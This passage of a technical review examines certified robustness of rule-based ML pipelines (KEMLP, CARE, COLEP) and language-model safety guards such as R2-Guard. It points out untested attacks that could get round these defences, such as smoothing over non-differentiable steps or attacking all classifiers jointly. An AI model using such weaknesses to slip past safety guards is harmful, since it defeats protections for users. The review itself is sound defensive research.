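The choice of settings probably inflates the results. Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values for the share of flipped training answers and reported the best results. They used 0.8 for the white-box attacks, 0.2 for the black-box attacks and natural corruptions, and 0.4 for the stickers. Someone deploying the system would have to choose one value without knowing which attack was coming. They also report consistent gains with the share fixed at 0.5, which suggests that the improvement doesn't depend on this tuning, though its size may. The clean accuracies reported for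 0.2 and 0.8 are almost all identical to two decimal places, so the reported loss of accuracy on clean images may come from a single setting.

### The attack nobody ran

None of the 46 tests directly attacks the main classifier and the detectors together. The usual white-box attack follows a system's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Some steps in KEMLP have no usable gradient, so Gürel and colleagues couldn't apply this attack to the whole pipeline. This hinders one method of attack but isn't evidence that no harmful perturbation exists. An attacker could replace those steps with a smooth approximation, or search for changes that spoil the segmentation.

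The black-box attack on the pipeline comes closest, but its substitute is a single network that learns from whole images. On clean training images, the pipeline's labels should nearly always match the true ones, so the substitute probably learns much the same thing as the main classifier and little about the detectors. The snow results fit this explanation. The attack built on a substitute for the pipeline lowered the main classifier's accuracy to 36.45%, while the attack built on a substitute for the main classifier itself lowered it only to 45.34%.

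Gürel and colleagues argue from the black-box results that the robustness doesn't come merely from hidden gradients, and the results support this for the attacks they ran. But 57.77% is only an upper estimate of accuracy against the worst snow pattern of that strength, and no amount of further testing could rule out a stronger attack.

### The same reasoning in language-model guards

A language-model guard is a classifier that screens what users send to a language model and what the model returns. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) takes probabilities for harm categories from three existing guards and connects the categories with rules such as "self-harm implies unsafe" and "self-harm instructions imply self-harm". A Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight, then computes the probability of "unsafe". In the paper's illustration, the rules raise this probability from 0.48 to 0.63.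 A faster version uses a probabilistic circuit, a graph of sums and products, to handle one group of related categories at a time. Its reasoning step takes about 6% as long, and it detects unsafe text equally well on average. People still have to write the categories and rules, but learning the weights requires no labelled text. Kang and Li learned them from simulated category scores and got results similar to those from real data.

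The R2-Guard paper measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every unsafe text scores above every safe one. Averaged over six test sets, R2-Guard scored 0.869 and LlamaGuard, a widely used guard, scored 0.772. An ensemble that takes the highest category score from the same three guards as R2-Guard, without rules, scored 0.816, so about half of the improvement over LlamaGuard came from combining several guards.

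Under six attacks, R2-Guard flagged 98.7% of unsafe prompts on average, compared with 74.7% for the ensemble. This gap is harder to interpret because the test set contains only unsafe prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. All the rules about "unsafe" are permissive, so with positive weights they can only raise the probability of "unsafe", even for harmless text. Even without an attack, R2-Guard flagged 100% of the prompts and the ensemble 88.3%. Two further attacks lowered R2-Guard's detection rate, but it remained higher than the other guards' rates.

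R2-Guard has no certificate because it lacks a proof of how far an attacker can lower the category probabilities by changing the text. The reasoning step would be a lesser obstacle because, with positive weights, the probability of "unsafe" rises with every category's probability, so the worst case is when each category's probability is at its lower limit.

Later guards also lack a certificate, but they use rules in different ways. *ShieldAgent* (2025) checks the actions of AI agents against written policies by logical reasoning, and reports higher accuracy than existing guards at lower cost. *PL-Guard* (2026) is closer to R2-Guard. Its neural models assign probabilities to the conditions in a policy, and a program in the probabilistic logic language ProbLog applies the rules. *GLiGuard* (2026) includes an absolute rule that changes the verdict on a prompt to "unsafe" if any attack category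 is predicted. *RSafe* (2025) uses no weighted rules and instead trains a language model to reason in text about the safety policies, rewarding it for correct verdicts.

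## Results of the first certified pipeline on images and text

Yang and colleagues certified the robustness of a pipeline of this kind, whereas KEMLP and the language-model guards have no such certificate. They compute a probability interval for each classifier, then bound the corrected probability over every combination of values in those intervals. The 2022 version of their work reports the pipeline's certified accuracy on road signs and stock news, with further experiments on four image datasets.

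### Road signs

The road-sign experiment uses the same 12 German signs and 3,888 test images as KEMLP. Thirteen attribute detectors bring the number of classifiers to 25. Yang and colleagues trained all of them on images with Gaussian noise and used the same amount for certification. The baseline is a smoothed network without rules. Each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence across all 25 classifiers together. Certifying one image took 5.39 seconds, so the whole test set would take just under six hours.

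The table shows certified accuracy in percent, first for smoothing alone and then for smoothing with the rules. The last row uses the best noise level for each method at each radius.

| Noise σ | Radius 0.12 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.50 | Radius 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 90.8 → 96.0 | 87.1 → 89.0 | 0.0 → 73.2 | 0.0 → 24.2 |
| 0.25 | 89.6 → 93.4 | 88.4 → 91.0 | 71.6 → 74.0 | 0.0 → 49.2 |
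| 0.50 | 84.0 → 89.3 | 80.2 → 85.4 | 73.2 → 75.5 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| Best | 90.8 → 96.0 | 88.4 → 91.0 | 73.2 → 75.5 | 61.7 → 62.5 |

The pipeline scores higher than the baseline in every cell, but in the last row its lead falls from 5.2 points at radius 0.12 to 0.8 at radius 1.00. The rules remove more than half of the baseline's failures at the smallest radius but only about one in fifty at the largest, a difference of 31 images in the full set of 3,888. This difference could come from chance variation in training, because the table gives a single figure for each setting and no spread between training runs.

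The intervals suggest that the gain should shrink as the attacker's budget grows. Suppose σ = 0.50 and an octagon detector gives a probability of 0.01 for a sign without an octagon. An attacker with a budget of 0.12 can raise that probability to at most 0.02, so an absolute rule that stop signs are octagons leaves a false "stop sign" label with at most 2% of its score. With a budget of 1.00, the attacker can raise the probability to 0.37, and the false label keeps 37% of its score. The same perturbation also weakens the evidence for the real sign's attributes.

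The listed road-sign rules alone can't raise any sign's probability, so this explanation assumes that lowering the probability of a wrong sign raises that of the correct one.

### Certified accuracy where smoothing alone gives zero

Yang and colleagues highlight the three cells in which the baseline certifies no images and the pipeline certifies between 24.2% and 73.2%. They argue that defenders often underestimate an attacker, and that a pipeline with rules still gives a useful guarantee when the noise was chosen for a smaller attack. In the abstract of their 2020 preprint, they similarly claimed that the pipeline can certify perturbations too large for existing methods.

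The sampling limit causes the zeros, which are exactly the cells beyond it. With 100,000 noisy copies, the limit is about 3.8σ, which is 0.46 for σ = 0.12 and 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Yang and colleagues also attribute the zeros to the looseness of the statistical test.

With more copies, the baseline would avoid two of its three 0% results. Even if one network handles all 12 signs, the pipeline runs 14 networks on each copy, including the detectors. For the same number of network evaluations, the baseline could use 1.4 million copies. The largest radius it could certify would then be 4.4σ, which is 0.53 for σ = 0.12 and 1.10 for σ = 0.25. It could therefore certify some images at radius 0.50 with σ = 0.12 and at radius 1.00 with σ = 0.25. How many is unknown, but comparing the pipeline with a baseline of 0% overstates what the rules add.

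It is less clear how the pipeline gets past the limit, because its own classifiers are also subject to it. The following calculations, which are not in the paper, assume 100,000 copies and divide the permitted failure probability among 25 classifiers. They also assume the most favourable case, in which a classifier gives the same answer on every copy.

At σ = 0.25 and radius 1.00, the attack shifts the input by 4 standard deviations, and the lower limit for a unanimous classifier is 0.39. An absolute permissive rule whose detector is also unanimous raises the main label from 0.39 to 0.51, just enough to certify it. At σ = 0.12 and radius 0.50, the shift is 4.2 standard deviations and the lower limit is 0.33, so certification needs two such rules. These results are therefore possible in principle, but only with permissive rules, and the published list has none. Preventive rules don't help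 here, even if the signs compete, because at this distance the attacker can push every output to the wrong side of 0.5, and the detectors then support the false sign.

The remaining cell, at σ = 0.12 and radius 1.00, is much harder to explain. The table lists 24.2% of the test set, about 940 images, as certified by the pipeline, but the shift at this radius is 8.3 standard deviations. The lower limit for a unanimous classifier is therefore about 0.000002, and the upper limit for a unanimous "no" is about 0.999998. An interval that wide carries no information about the image, and a permissive rule that uses such a detector multiplies the odds by 1.000002. Yang and colleagues would have needed more than 10¹⁷ noisy copies of each image to raise a classifier's lower limit to one half.

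One possible explanation is that the rules alone favour some signs. A system that always answers "yield" is perfectly robust, and its certified accuracy at any radius is the share of yield signs in the test set. A milder version of this effect occurs in the calculation for 4 standard deviations. If every classifier outputs 0.5, an absolute permissive rule gives its label a probability of two thirds, because the rule excludes one of the two worlds in which the label is false.

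At 8.3 standard deviations, however, a favoured sign would need an advantage of about 500,000 to one to overcome the main classifier's lower limit. The system would then return the same sign for practically every image. The most common of the 12 signs, the speed limit of 50, makes up only about 15% of the images of these signs in GTSRB, so always returning it can't produce 24.2%. Such a system also couldn't reach the pipeline's 96.0% at radius 0.12 with the same noise. The explanation can be right only if the scoring accepts several signs as correct for the same image, or if the rule weights differ between radii.

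The table describes perturbations of the input image, which every network receives. This does not match another candidate, an attack that reaches only some of the classifiers, in which case the rules could rely on the normal outputs of the others.

The pipeline's probabilities may also lack the correction for sampling error, though this is a conjecture and the paper's description of its method does include the correction. If all noisy copies receive the same answer, the uncorrected estimate is exactly 1. Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite, so subtracting 8.3 from it changes nothing and the image appears safe at any radius. This error would produce positive figures in all three cells, but the certificates there would not hold with the stated 99.9% confidence. It would be easy to detect, because certified accuracy would level off above zero as the radius increased.

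The official code, *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline*, has a folder for the road-sign experiment, so other researchers could test these explanations by rerunning the experiment at larger radii. Until someone does, it is best to leave the 24.2% out of any assessment of what rules can do, and the 73.2% and 49.2% need an explanation of which rules produced them.

The row of best results uses none of the three cells. Its entries are for shifts of only 1 or 2 standard deviations, where the lower limit for a unanimous classifier stays above 0.95 even with the correction. A missing correction would therefore have inflated these figures much less, although a gain as small as 0.8 points might disappear once the correction is applied.

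### Stock news

The text experiment uses 4,810 articles from 2006 to 2013 about nine companies' share prices. Yang and colleagues split the articles by date, so the test articles are later than the training articles. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model that turns text into numerical features, to extract the facts that the arithmetic rules connect.

Yang and colleagues found no good certification method for discrete text, so they assumed that each classifier's output probability could change by at most C and certified only the reasoning step. The experiment does not relate C to a number of altered words. If replacing one word can lower a probability by 0.9, a certificate for C = 0.5 does not protect the article against that change.

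| Assumed change in each output | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.5 | 94.7 | 100.0 |
| 0.9 | 38.4 | 58.8 |

The gain in percentage points grows with the size of the attack, the opposite of the road-sign result. This is mostly because the baseline leaves little room for improvement at an attack size of 0.1. Measured as the share of failures removed, the benefit falls here too, from 100% at 0.1 and 0.5 to a third at 0.9.

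The baseline figures don't fit the paper's definition of certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the lower limit for the true label exceeds 0.5. A classifier can't output more than 1, so the lower limit is at most 0.5 if an attacker can lower any output by 0.5, and at most 0.1 if the attacker can lower it by 0.9. The baseline should certify nothing in either case, but the table gives 94.7% and 38.4%.

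A histogram in the same part of the paper instead compares the lower limit for the correct answer with the upper limit for the most likely wrong one, but this doesn't resolve the problem. Suppose the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and every wrong answer 0. With C = 0.5, the attacker can lower the correct answer to 0.5 and raise a wrong one to 0.5, which is a tie at best. With C = 0.9, the wrong answer can lead by 0.8.

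The numbers are possible if the attack lowers the probability of the correct answer without raising that of any wrong one. An input then passes when the correct answer leads the most likely wrong answer by more than C. A well-trained classifier could plausibly have a lead above 0.5 on 94.7% of articles and above 0.9 on 38.4%. The experiments section doesn't state this criterion, so it is only a guess at what Yang and colleagues measured.

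If the guess is right, the certificates are weaker than they appear. The probabilities of competing answers sum to 1, so any probability the correct answer loses goes to the others, and in the worst case it all goes to the runner-up. For the baseline, requiring a lead of C therefore allows each of the two outputs to move by C/2. The three rows would then correspond to changes of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45. If both columns use the same measure, comparing them would still be informative, and the improvement from 38.4% to 58.8% would be the largest reliable gain in the paper. But that gain would not show that the pipeline withstands a change of 0.9 in every output.

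No set of rules could withstand such an attack if the article contained other numbers that also satisfied the rules. Suppose the true prices are $50 and $48, and the article also mentions $25 and $24, which is also a fall of 4%. An attacker can move both price readings to the second pair without breaking a rule or changing the other two outputs, because the arithmetic checks only how the prices relate to each other.

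### Primates, words, digits and small photographs

Yang and colleagues report that rules also improved certified robustness on PrimateNet, Word50, MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Sensing Reasoning Pipeline* lists a folder for each of these experiments except CIFAR-10.

An invented example shows how the random groups used for MNIST can support a certificate. Suppose exactly one digit is present, and an attack shifts every classifier by one standard deviation. The main classifier gives the true digit a probability of 0.70, which the attack can lower to 0.32. In the worst case, the other 0.68 all goes to one wrong digit. Each group detector gives 0.99 for a group that contains the true digit and 0.01 for one that doesn't, and the attack can change these to 0.91 and 0.09.

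Each digit belongs to two of the five groups. If no two digits belong to the same pair, the worst-case rival shares one group with the true digit. With absolute rules, the group that only the true digit belongs to leaves it with 91% of its score, while the group that only the rival belongs to leaves the rival with 9%. The shared group lowers both scores by the same proportion, so its effect cancels out. The true digit's lower limit rises from 0.32 to 0.82, so the system can certify an answer that the main classifier could not certify alone. Against a rival that shares neither group, the lower limit is 0.98.

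The ten-word experiment works the same way, with letters instead of groups. Under the same attack, with a weight of 2 on the letter rules and absolute exclusions between letters, the lower limit for the true word is 0.75 if the rival differs from it in one letter, 0.95 if it differs in two, and above 0.99 if it differs in all five. On PrimateNet, a rival from the same group as the true primate has the same concepts, so the lower limit remains 0.32.

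In all three cases, the strength of the certificate depends on how many detectors distinguish the true label from the nearest other label and on how reliable those detectors are under attack. The meaning of the concepts affects the certificate only through how reliably the networks can recognize them.

By this measure, the ten random groups for CIFAR-10 should be more useful than those for MNIST, because two categories differ on average in about five of them. But each group mixes unrelated categories, so a detector may have to learn to answer "yes" for an aeroplane, a frog and a truck. If noise makes it less confident about any of them, its interval widens and the rule contributes less.

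## CARE and approximate reasoning with a graph network

Yang and colleagues reduced Word50 to ten words so that their reasoning component had only about a million possible worlds to add up. Zhang and colleagues designed CARE to handle all 50 words, as well as the 50 animals of AwA2 with their 85 attributes and 28 groups. CARE trains another neural network to estimate the corrected probabilities without adding up worlds.

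### Why adding up the worlds fails

For AwA2, the Markov logic network has 163 statements, one for each animal, attribute and group, and 1,590 rules. Each statement can be true or false, so there are 2¹⁶³ (about 10⁴⁹) possible worlds. Computing the partition function, the sum of these worlds' scores, is #P-complete in general. This means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, so nobody expects to find a fast method that works for every set of rules. CARE also has to repeat the inference for each of the 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph.

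Exact inference can be much easier for particular sets of rules than in the general case. If exactly one of the 50 animals is present, a program can consider the animals one at a time. Once the animal is fixed, no rule links one attribute to another, so the sum over all combinations of attributes becomes a product of 85 small factors. The 28 groups form a tree, so a program can also sum over them quickly. Exact inference for AwA2 should therefore take only a few thousand small calculations per noisy copy, although the paper doesn't consider this shortcut.

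Word50 is harder because the rules for inferring a word from three or more letters make the five positions depend on one another. Even if each world has exactly one word and one letter per position, there are 50 × 26⁵ worlds, or nearly 600 million, and each image has 100,000 noisy copies. With a general approximation, people also don't need to find a new shortcut whenever the rules change.

### The graph and its nodes

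A graph convolutional network is a neural network that works on nodes joined by edges. In CARE, each label has a node, and an edge joins two labels that appear in the same rule, such as "raccoon" and "furry". Each node starts with a learned list of 512 numbers, multiplied by the probability from the label's classifier. In each layer, every node combines its own numbers with those of its neighbours. After two layers, evidence about pandas can affect "raccoon" through the attribute "furry", which the two animals share. The output is a corrected probability for every label. Computation time grows in proportion to the number of edges, so twice as many rules take roughly twice as long.

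An edge records only that two labels share a rule. "Stop sign implies octagon" and "octagon implies stop sign" would normally give the same edge, so the network has to learn the difference during training. Zhang and colleagues put slightly more information into two of the graphs. For road signs, the edges between attributes point from the narrower attribute to the broader one. For PDF files, they added nodes for statements such as "this path is absent", because half of the rules between labels and features involve a missing path.

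### The quantity that training maximizes

Let P be the Markov logic network's distribution over worlds, and let Q be the graph network's distribution. The graph network is trained to bring Q close to P.

Q is much simpler than P. It uses the mean-field assumption, which treats the labels as independent, so the probability of a world is the product of the label probabilities. For AwA2, 163 numbers fully describe Q. The main classifier's label probabilities must still sum to 1.

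The standard way to fit such an approximation is to maximize a quantity called the evidence lower bound. CARE treats all the labels as unobserved, and the bound becomes

average over Q of [total weight of the rules true in the world − log Q(world)] − log Z.

The rules here include the one-statement rules that encode the classifiers' outputs. The bound can't exceed zero, and it reaches zero only if Q and P are identical. Its first term is higher when Q gives more probability to worlds that satisfy the rules and agree with the classifiers. The term with log Q is higher when Q spreads probability over many worlds, which discourages putting all of it on the single best one. The partition function Z doesn't depend on Q, so training the graph network doesn't require computing Z's sum over 10⁴⁹ worlds.

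The mean-field assumption introduces error even with one rule. Suppose a stop-sign classifier and an octagon detector both output 0.5, and "stop sign implies octagon" has weight 3. The exact probability of a stop sign is 0.34, while the best independent approximation gives 0.29. If the rule is absolute, the exact probability is one third. But an independent distribution that is uncertain about both labels always assigns some probability to the forbidden case of a stop sign without an octagon. The best approximations therefore make one label certain, which gives the stop sign a probability of either 0 or 0.5.

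### The two training steps

Training alternates between the graph network and the rule weights, a procedure known as expectation maximization.

The expectation step trains the graph network while keeping the rule weights fixed. Training a network normally means following a gradient, but a rule is either true or false in a given world, so its truth has no useful gradient. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient by sampling. They draw worlds from Q and score each one by the total weight of its satisfied rules minus log Q(world). They then subtract the average score, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing the expected gradient, and adjust the network so that worlds with above-average scores become more probable.

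This requires checking every rule in every sampled world. If true is 1 and false is 0, "panda implies furry" fails only if panda − furry is greater than 0, and "big cat implies lion or tiger" fails only if big cat − (lion + tiger) is greater than 0. Similar expressions cover rules with several conditions or consequences, so one matrix multiplication can check all 1,590 rules in all the sampled worlds.

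The maximization step holds the graph network fixed and adjusts the rule weights to make worlds drawn from Q more probable under P. The partition function can't be ignored here because it depends on the weights. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the probability of a whole world with the pseudo-likelihood, which is the product, over all labels, of the probability of each label's value given the values of the others. Each factor compares only two worlds, one with the label true and one with it false, and only the rules that mention the label affect the comparison. For AwA2, this means 163 two-way comparisons per sampled world.

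If a rule holds in every world that the step covers, its gradient is never negative, so its weight keeps rising until training stops. In these datasets, most attribute labels follow from the main label, so the training labels never break the attribute rules. The learned weights therefore depend partly on how long training lasts.

### The supervised loss

Zhang and colleagues also train the graph network on the correct labels. The training objective is the evidence lower bound plus η times the sum of log Q(correct value) over all labels, where η sets the strength of this supervision.

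The extra term rewards the graph network for predicting the true label even when the rules and the classifiers favor a different one. Without it, the network would be trained only to match the Markov logic network's answer, right or wrong. Suppose a single yes-or-no label is true, but the Markov logic network gives it a probability of 0.10. The value of Q that maximizes the combined objective is then 0.22 for η = 0.2, 0.37 for η = 0.6, and 0.48 for η = 1.

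The values of η fall within this range for two of the datasets. For AwA2, η was 0.2 at the lowest noise level and 0.6 at the other two, and for Word50 it ranged from 0.6 to 1.0. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.25 for road signs and from 0.05 to 0.10 for PDF files. Zhang and colleagues explain that training with more noise generally requires a larger η to keep accuracy high on unattacked images.

CARE's reasoning component is therefore partly an ordinary classifier that takes the other classifiers' outputs as input. It can learn patterns that aren't in the rules, for example that the detector for one attribute is unreliable in heavy noise or that the classifiers often confuse two animals. It can also learn to ignore a rule that doesn't help.

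At test time, the system passes the classifiers' probabilities through the graph network and returns the main label with the highest output. It doesn't evaluate the rules or use the rule weights, which affected only training. Correcting a rule after deployment would mean retraining the graph network.

### The certificate covers the whole pipeline

Zhang and colleagues apply randomized smoothing to the whole pipeline, from the image to the corrected label. Every classifier receives the same noisy copy of the image, the graph network turns their outputs into one label, and the procedure counts how often each label results. The formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives the certified radius, as it would for a single network.

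That formula holds for any function from images to labels, so a certificate remains valid even if the graph network approximates the Markov logic network poorly or its answers break the rules. A poor approximation can still lower certified accuracy, because fewer noisy copies then receive the right label. Since the proof doesn't require the answers to satisfy the rules, the certificate guarantees only that the main label will stay the same, and that label may contradict the attributes the system reports.

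The sampling limit, about 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000, applies to CARE as it does to a single network. Once every copy receives the right label, a better reasoning component cannot increase the certified radius further. CARE therefore certifies no images in exactly the table cells where the baselines certify none. One of these cells covers road signs at σ = 0.12 and radius 0.50, where Yang and colleagues reported 73.2% for their own pipeline.

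Some of the AwA2 results are at this limit. At σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius is 0.7997, but the table lists 75.0% for CARE at a radius of 0.80, presumably because of rounding. An image counts towards that 75.0% only if all 10,000 copies received the correct label.

### Certified accuracy

The baselines for the three image datasets are smoothed networks that use no concepts. One is trained only on noisy images, another also on adversarial images, and a third with a penalty for giving different answers to different noisy copies of the same image. A fourth is a weighted ensemble of six networks. Zhang and colleagues also tested a multi-task system trained on the same extra labels as CARE but without rules. For PDF files, the baselines are a single smoothed network, the ensemble and the multi-task system.

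The table shows certified accuracy in percent at the radii the paper highlights. Certificates hold with 99.9% confidence per input, and each figure uses the noise level that gave the best result for that method.

| Dataset | Radius | Test inputs | Best baseline without extra labels | Multi-task baseline | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | l2, 2.0 | 500 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 61.8 |
| Word50 | l2, 0.5 | 500 | 24.8 | 11.8 | 73.6 |
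| Road signs | l2, 0.4 | 486 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| PDF files | l0, 7 | 615 | 22.6 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

The paper's multi-task results for AwA2 are doubtful. They are identical to the results it gives elsewhere for a linear classifier on top of the concept outputs, so one set may be a copying error.

On AwA2, CARE leads by 12.4 points with no perturbation and by 28.2 points at radius 1.6. Much of this lead has little to do with attacks. With σ = 1.00, the noise level used for the 61.8%, CARE classifies 87.0% of unperturbed photographs correctly, and the best baseline 62.2%. This 24.8-point gap is almost as large as the 25.8-point gap at radius 2.0. A photograph with that much noise is hard to recognize, and many rough judgements about fur, tails and habitat seem to help the system name the animal. Under smoothing, better recognition of noisy photographs gives a larger certified radius, because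 the certificate depends only on how many noisy copies receive the right label.

The paper gives two sets of results for the full system on AwA2. The main table takes the best of three versions of CARE at each radius, one for each way of training the main classifier. A later table, which varies the number of concepts, uses only the version whose main classifier was trained with noise alone. At radius 2.0 and σ = 1.00, certified accuracy is 61.8% in the main table and 61.0% in the later one. The difference is larger near the sampling limit, with 44.0% and 34.6% at radius 1.6 and σ = 0.50. The later table allows the most direct comparison with that same main classifier used alone, which certifies 22.8% at radius 2.0 and σ = 1.00.

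CARE's gain is largest on Word50, but the word classifier there is weak. It is a plain network with two hidden layers, and when trained with noise at σ = 0.12, it identifies only 48.6% of unperturbed words. The letter classifiers have an easier task and get 72.0% of letters right. Any three letters determine a word on the list, so if errors in different positions were independent, a system that read only the letters would identify about 86% of words. CARE identifies 97.0%. The rules therefore let CARE use the letters to identify words more reliably than the word classifier does alone, and the gain might be smaller with a better word classifier.

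CARE also corrects the letters, certifying 55.6% of them at radius 0.5, compared with 30.0% for the best baseline. When the system recognizes the rest of a word, it can identify a letter that is unreadable on its own.

For road signs, the gain at radius 0.4 is about five images, which could easily be chance. CARE leads the best baseline by at most 1.4 points at the radii in the table, and at two of them it only ties. The choice of concepts may partly explain this. Twelve of the 20 attributes belong to exactly one sign, so the octagon detector, for example, has the same positive training examples as a stop-sign detector and can add little to the main classifier, which already learns to recognize stop signs. In the road-sign pipeline of Gürel and colleagues, the detectors at least received different parts of the image.

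In the PDF experiment, the extra labels account for nearly all of CARE's improvement over the ensemble. An attacker can switch some of a file's features, and the concept classifiers try to recover the original values of 14 of them from the rest. In the paper's illustration, the attacker removes the entry for a script that runs on opening, and the detector infers it from the remaining entries. With seven features changed, CARE certifies 54.5% of files and the ensemble 22.6%, the comparison highlighted in the paper's introduction. The multi-task baseline, which also uses the extra labels, certifies 53.8%, only about four files fewer than CARE out of 615.

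Against a smaller attack of five changed features, the ensemble certifies 72.5%, the multi-task baseline 72.7% and CARE 77.4%. The extra labels alone add only 0.2 points here, so CARE's 4.7-point lead over the multi-task baseline must come from its graph network or its separate concept classifiers. At the highlighted radius, CARE has its largest improvement over the ensemble but one of its smallest over the multi-task baseline.

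Sampling causes some of the jumps in certified accuracy between radii. In the setting with the largest radii, the published limits fit noise that flips each feature with a probability of 0.2. Under that assumption, a file is certified at seven changes if no more than about a dozen of its 100,000 noisy copies are mislabeled, but at eight or nine changes only if none are. This would explain why CARE's certified accuracy falls from 54.5% at seven changes to 13.5% at eight and stays there at nine.

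CARE's lead over the multi-task baseline is largest on AwA2 and Word50, the two datasets with the strongest supervision. The supervision may not be the cause, since these datasets also have the most rules and the least accurate baselines. Still, the largest gains come from the graph networks that were least constrained to follow the rules.

### Accuracy under attack

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the systems directly, using the same test images. Their attack changes an image in up to 100 small steps, keeping the total change within a limit. Each step lowers the main classifier's average probability for the true label over 100 noisy copies of the image. They then ran the complete pipeline on the resulting image.

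On AwA2 with σ = 1.00, CARE kept 68.6% accuracy against changes of l2 norm 3.0, compared with 31.6% for the best baseline. On Word50 with σ = 0.25, the figures at norm 1.2 were 80.2% and 3.2%. The road-sign results were again close, at 52.5% and 52.3% for σ = 0.12 and norm 1.8.

The attack targets only the main classifier, as in the KEMLP tests, and this favours the system with rules. The perturbation affects CARE's concept classifiers only if it happens to fool them too. To measure how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues attacked each of 12 AwA2 classifiers in turn and tested the perturbed images on the others. Usually only a few of the others lost much accuracy. In one example, an attack made the main classifier label a dolphin as a panda. It also flipped the outputs of the detectors for spots and paws, but those for flippers, tough skin and swimming did not change, and CARE returned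 "dolphin".

A strong enough attack on the main classifier can still defeat the pipeline. When the attacker could change every pixel value of an AwA2 image by up to 8/255, CARE's accuracy fell to 3.4% at σ = 0.25, though it was 37.2% at σ = 1.00. Such a change can have an l2 norm of about 12, far beyond any certified radius in the table. At σ = 0.25, either the perturbation fooled many concept classifiers too, or the graph network relied so heavily on the main classifier that the others couldn't correct it.

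Some of the road-sign accuracies under attack are lower than the certified accuracies at the same perturbation size. At σ = 0.25 and norm 0.6, for example, the adversarially trained baseline scored 73.9% under attack but had a certified accuracy of 75.3%. This apparent contradiction probably arises because the prediction procedure abstains when the vote among noisy copies is close. A certificate guarantees that the true label keeps more than half of the votes over all possible noise, but the sample of noisy copies may be too small to confirm a narrow majority.

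For Word50 only, Zhang and colleagues also attacked the word classifier and the letter classifiers together by raising their average loss. The table shows CARE's results at σ = 0.25, using the highest figure where the paper tests several versions.

| Size of change (l2) | Word classifier attacked | Word and letter classifiers attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 84.2 | 74.2 | 43.6 |
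| 1.2 | 80.2 | 58.6 | 0.0 |

At the largest size, the joint attack more than doubles the error rate, from 19.8% to 41.4%. Much of the accuracy in the first test therefore depended on the letter classifiers not being attacked. Under the joint attack, CARE still does far better than its word classifier alone, which scores at most 25.0% on the same images.

The joint attack is also weaker than it could be. It pushes each classifier away from its correct answer separately, so the wrong letters may not spell a word, and the rules can then expose the inconsistency. A stronger attack would choose a wrong word and push all five letters towards it. CARE's graph network is a neural network, so CARE has no step that blocks gradients, unlike the road-sign pipeline of Gürel and colleagues. An attacker could therefore follow the gradient of the final answer through the graph network and every classifier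 at once, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report this attack. For changes of size 0.8, the true robust accuracy of the best version lies between the certified 43.6% and the 74.2% measured under the joint attack.

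## COLEP and guaranteed prediction sets

CARE and the pipeline of Yang and colleagues certify one label per image, or none when the evidence is too weak. A classifier can instead return a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, called the coverage. COLEP, by Kang and colleagues, uses logical rules to correct the probabilities from which it builds these sets, and aims to keep coverage at 90% under attack.

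### Calibration and exchangeable data

The prediction sets come from conformal prediction, a method that works with any trained classifier. It needs a calibration set of labelled images that the classifier has not trained on. Each calibration image receives a score for how poorly the classifier's output fits the true label, for example one minus the probability the classifier assigns to that label. These scores determine a threshold, and the prediction set for a new image contains every label whose score is at or below it.

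Kang and colleagues calibrate their road-sign system on 973 images. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 877th smallest score. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 974 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 877/974 chance, just over 90%, of being at or below the threshold. This assumes only that the images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but an inaccurate one has a higher threshold and larger prediction sets.

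Coverage is an average over images, so a system could reach 90% overall while missing most stop signs. A set of all 12 signs always contains the true one, so coverage means little without the average set size.

An attack breaks exchangeability because the attacker changes the new image but not the calibration images. In their conference slides, Kang and colleagues report that standard conformal sets for road signs had 31% coverage under attacks with an l2 norm of 0.125, 4.8% at 0.25 and 0.3% at 0.50. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) describes attacks that instead leave the true label in the set but add so many other labels that the set is of little use.

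Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) restored the guarantee with randomized smoothing in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*. Their method, RSCP, averages each score over Gaussian noise and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. As with the smoothed classifiers in the earlier systems, an attack of size δ can raise the result by at most δ/σ, so RSCP adds δ/σ to the threshold. This margin is the same for every image and label, however stable the classifier is there. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023) criticizes RSCP for tending to produce large sets. Kang and colleagues use RSCP as their baseline.

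### One circuit for each type of knowledge

COLEP computes its corrected probabilities with probabilistic circuits, graphs in which the lowest nodes hold the classifiers' probabilities and the nodes above them multiply or add. For the rule "stop sign implies octagon", the circuit has four product nodes, one for each combination of the two labels, and a sum node on top. Each product node multiplies the probabilities of its two label values, and includes a factor of eʷ if the combination satisfies the rule.

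The paper's disguised speed-limit sign gets a probability of 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0 for "octagon", so the two products with an octagon are zero. At the weight of 1.5 used in the experiments, eʷ is about 4.48, so the other two products are 0.9 for a stop sign without an octagon and 0.448 for neither. The corrected probability of "stop sign" is 0.9/1.348, or 0.67. The false label is still more likely than not, because lowering its probability to one half would take a weight of 2.2.

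This is the same distribution that a Markov logic network defines for the rule. The circuit only organizes the sum. It gives exact answers if each product node multiplies nodes about different labels and each sum node adds nodes about the same labels. The sum over a label's two values can then be done at the bottom of the graph, and the computation time is proportional to the number of nodes. Herold and von Gaisberg-Helfenberg, in *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification*, review these conditions and the exact calculations they allow.

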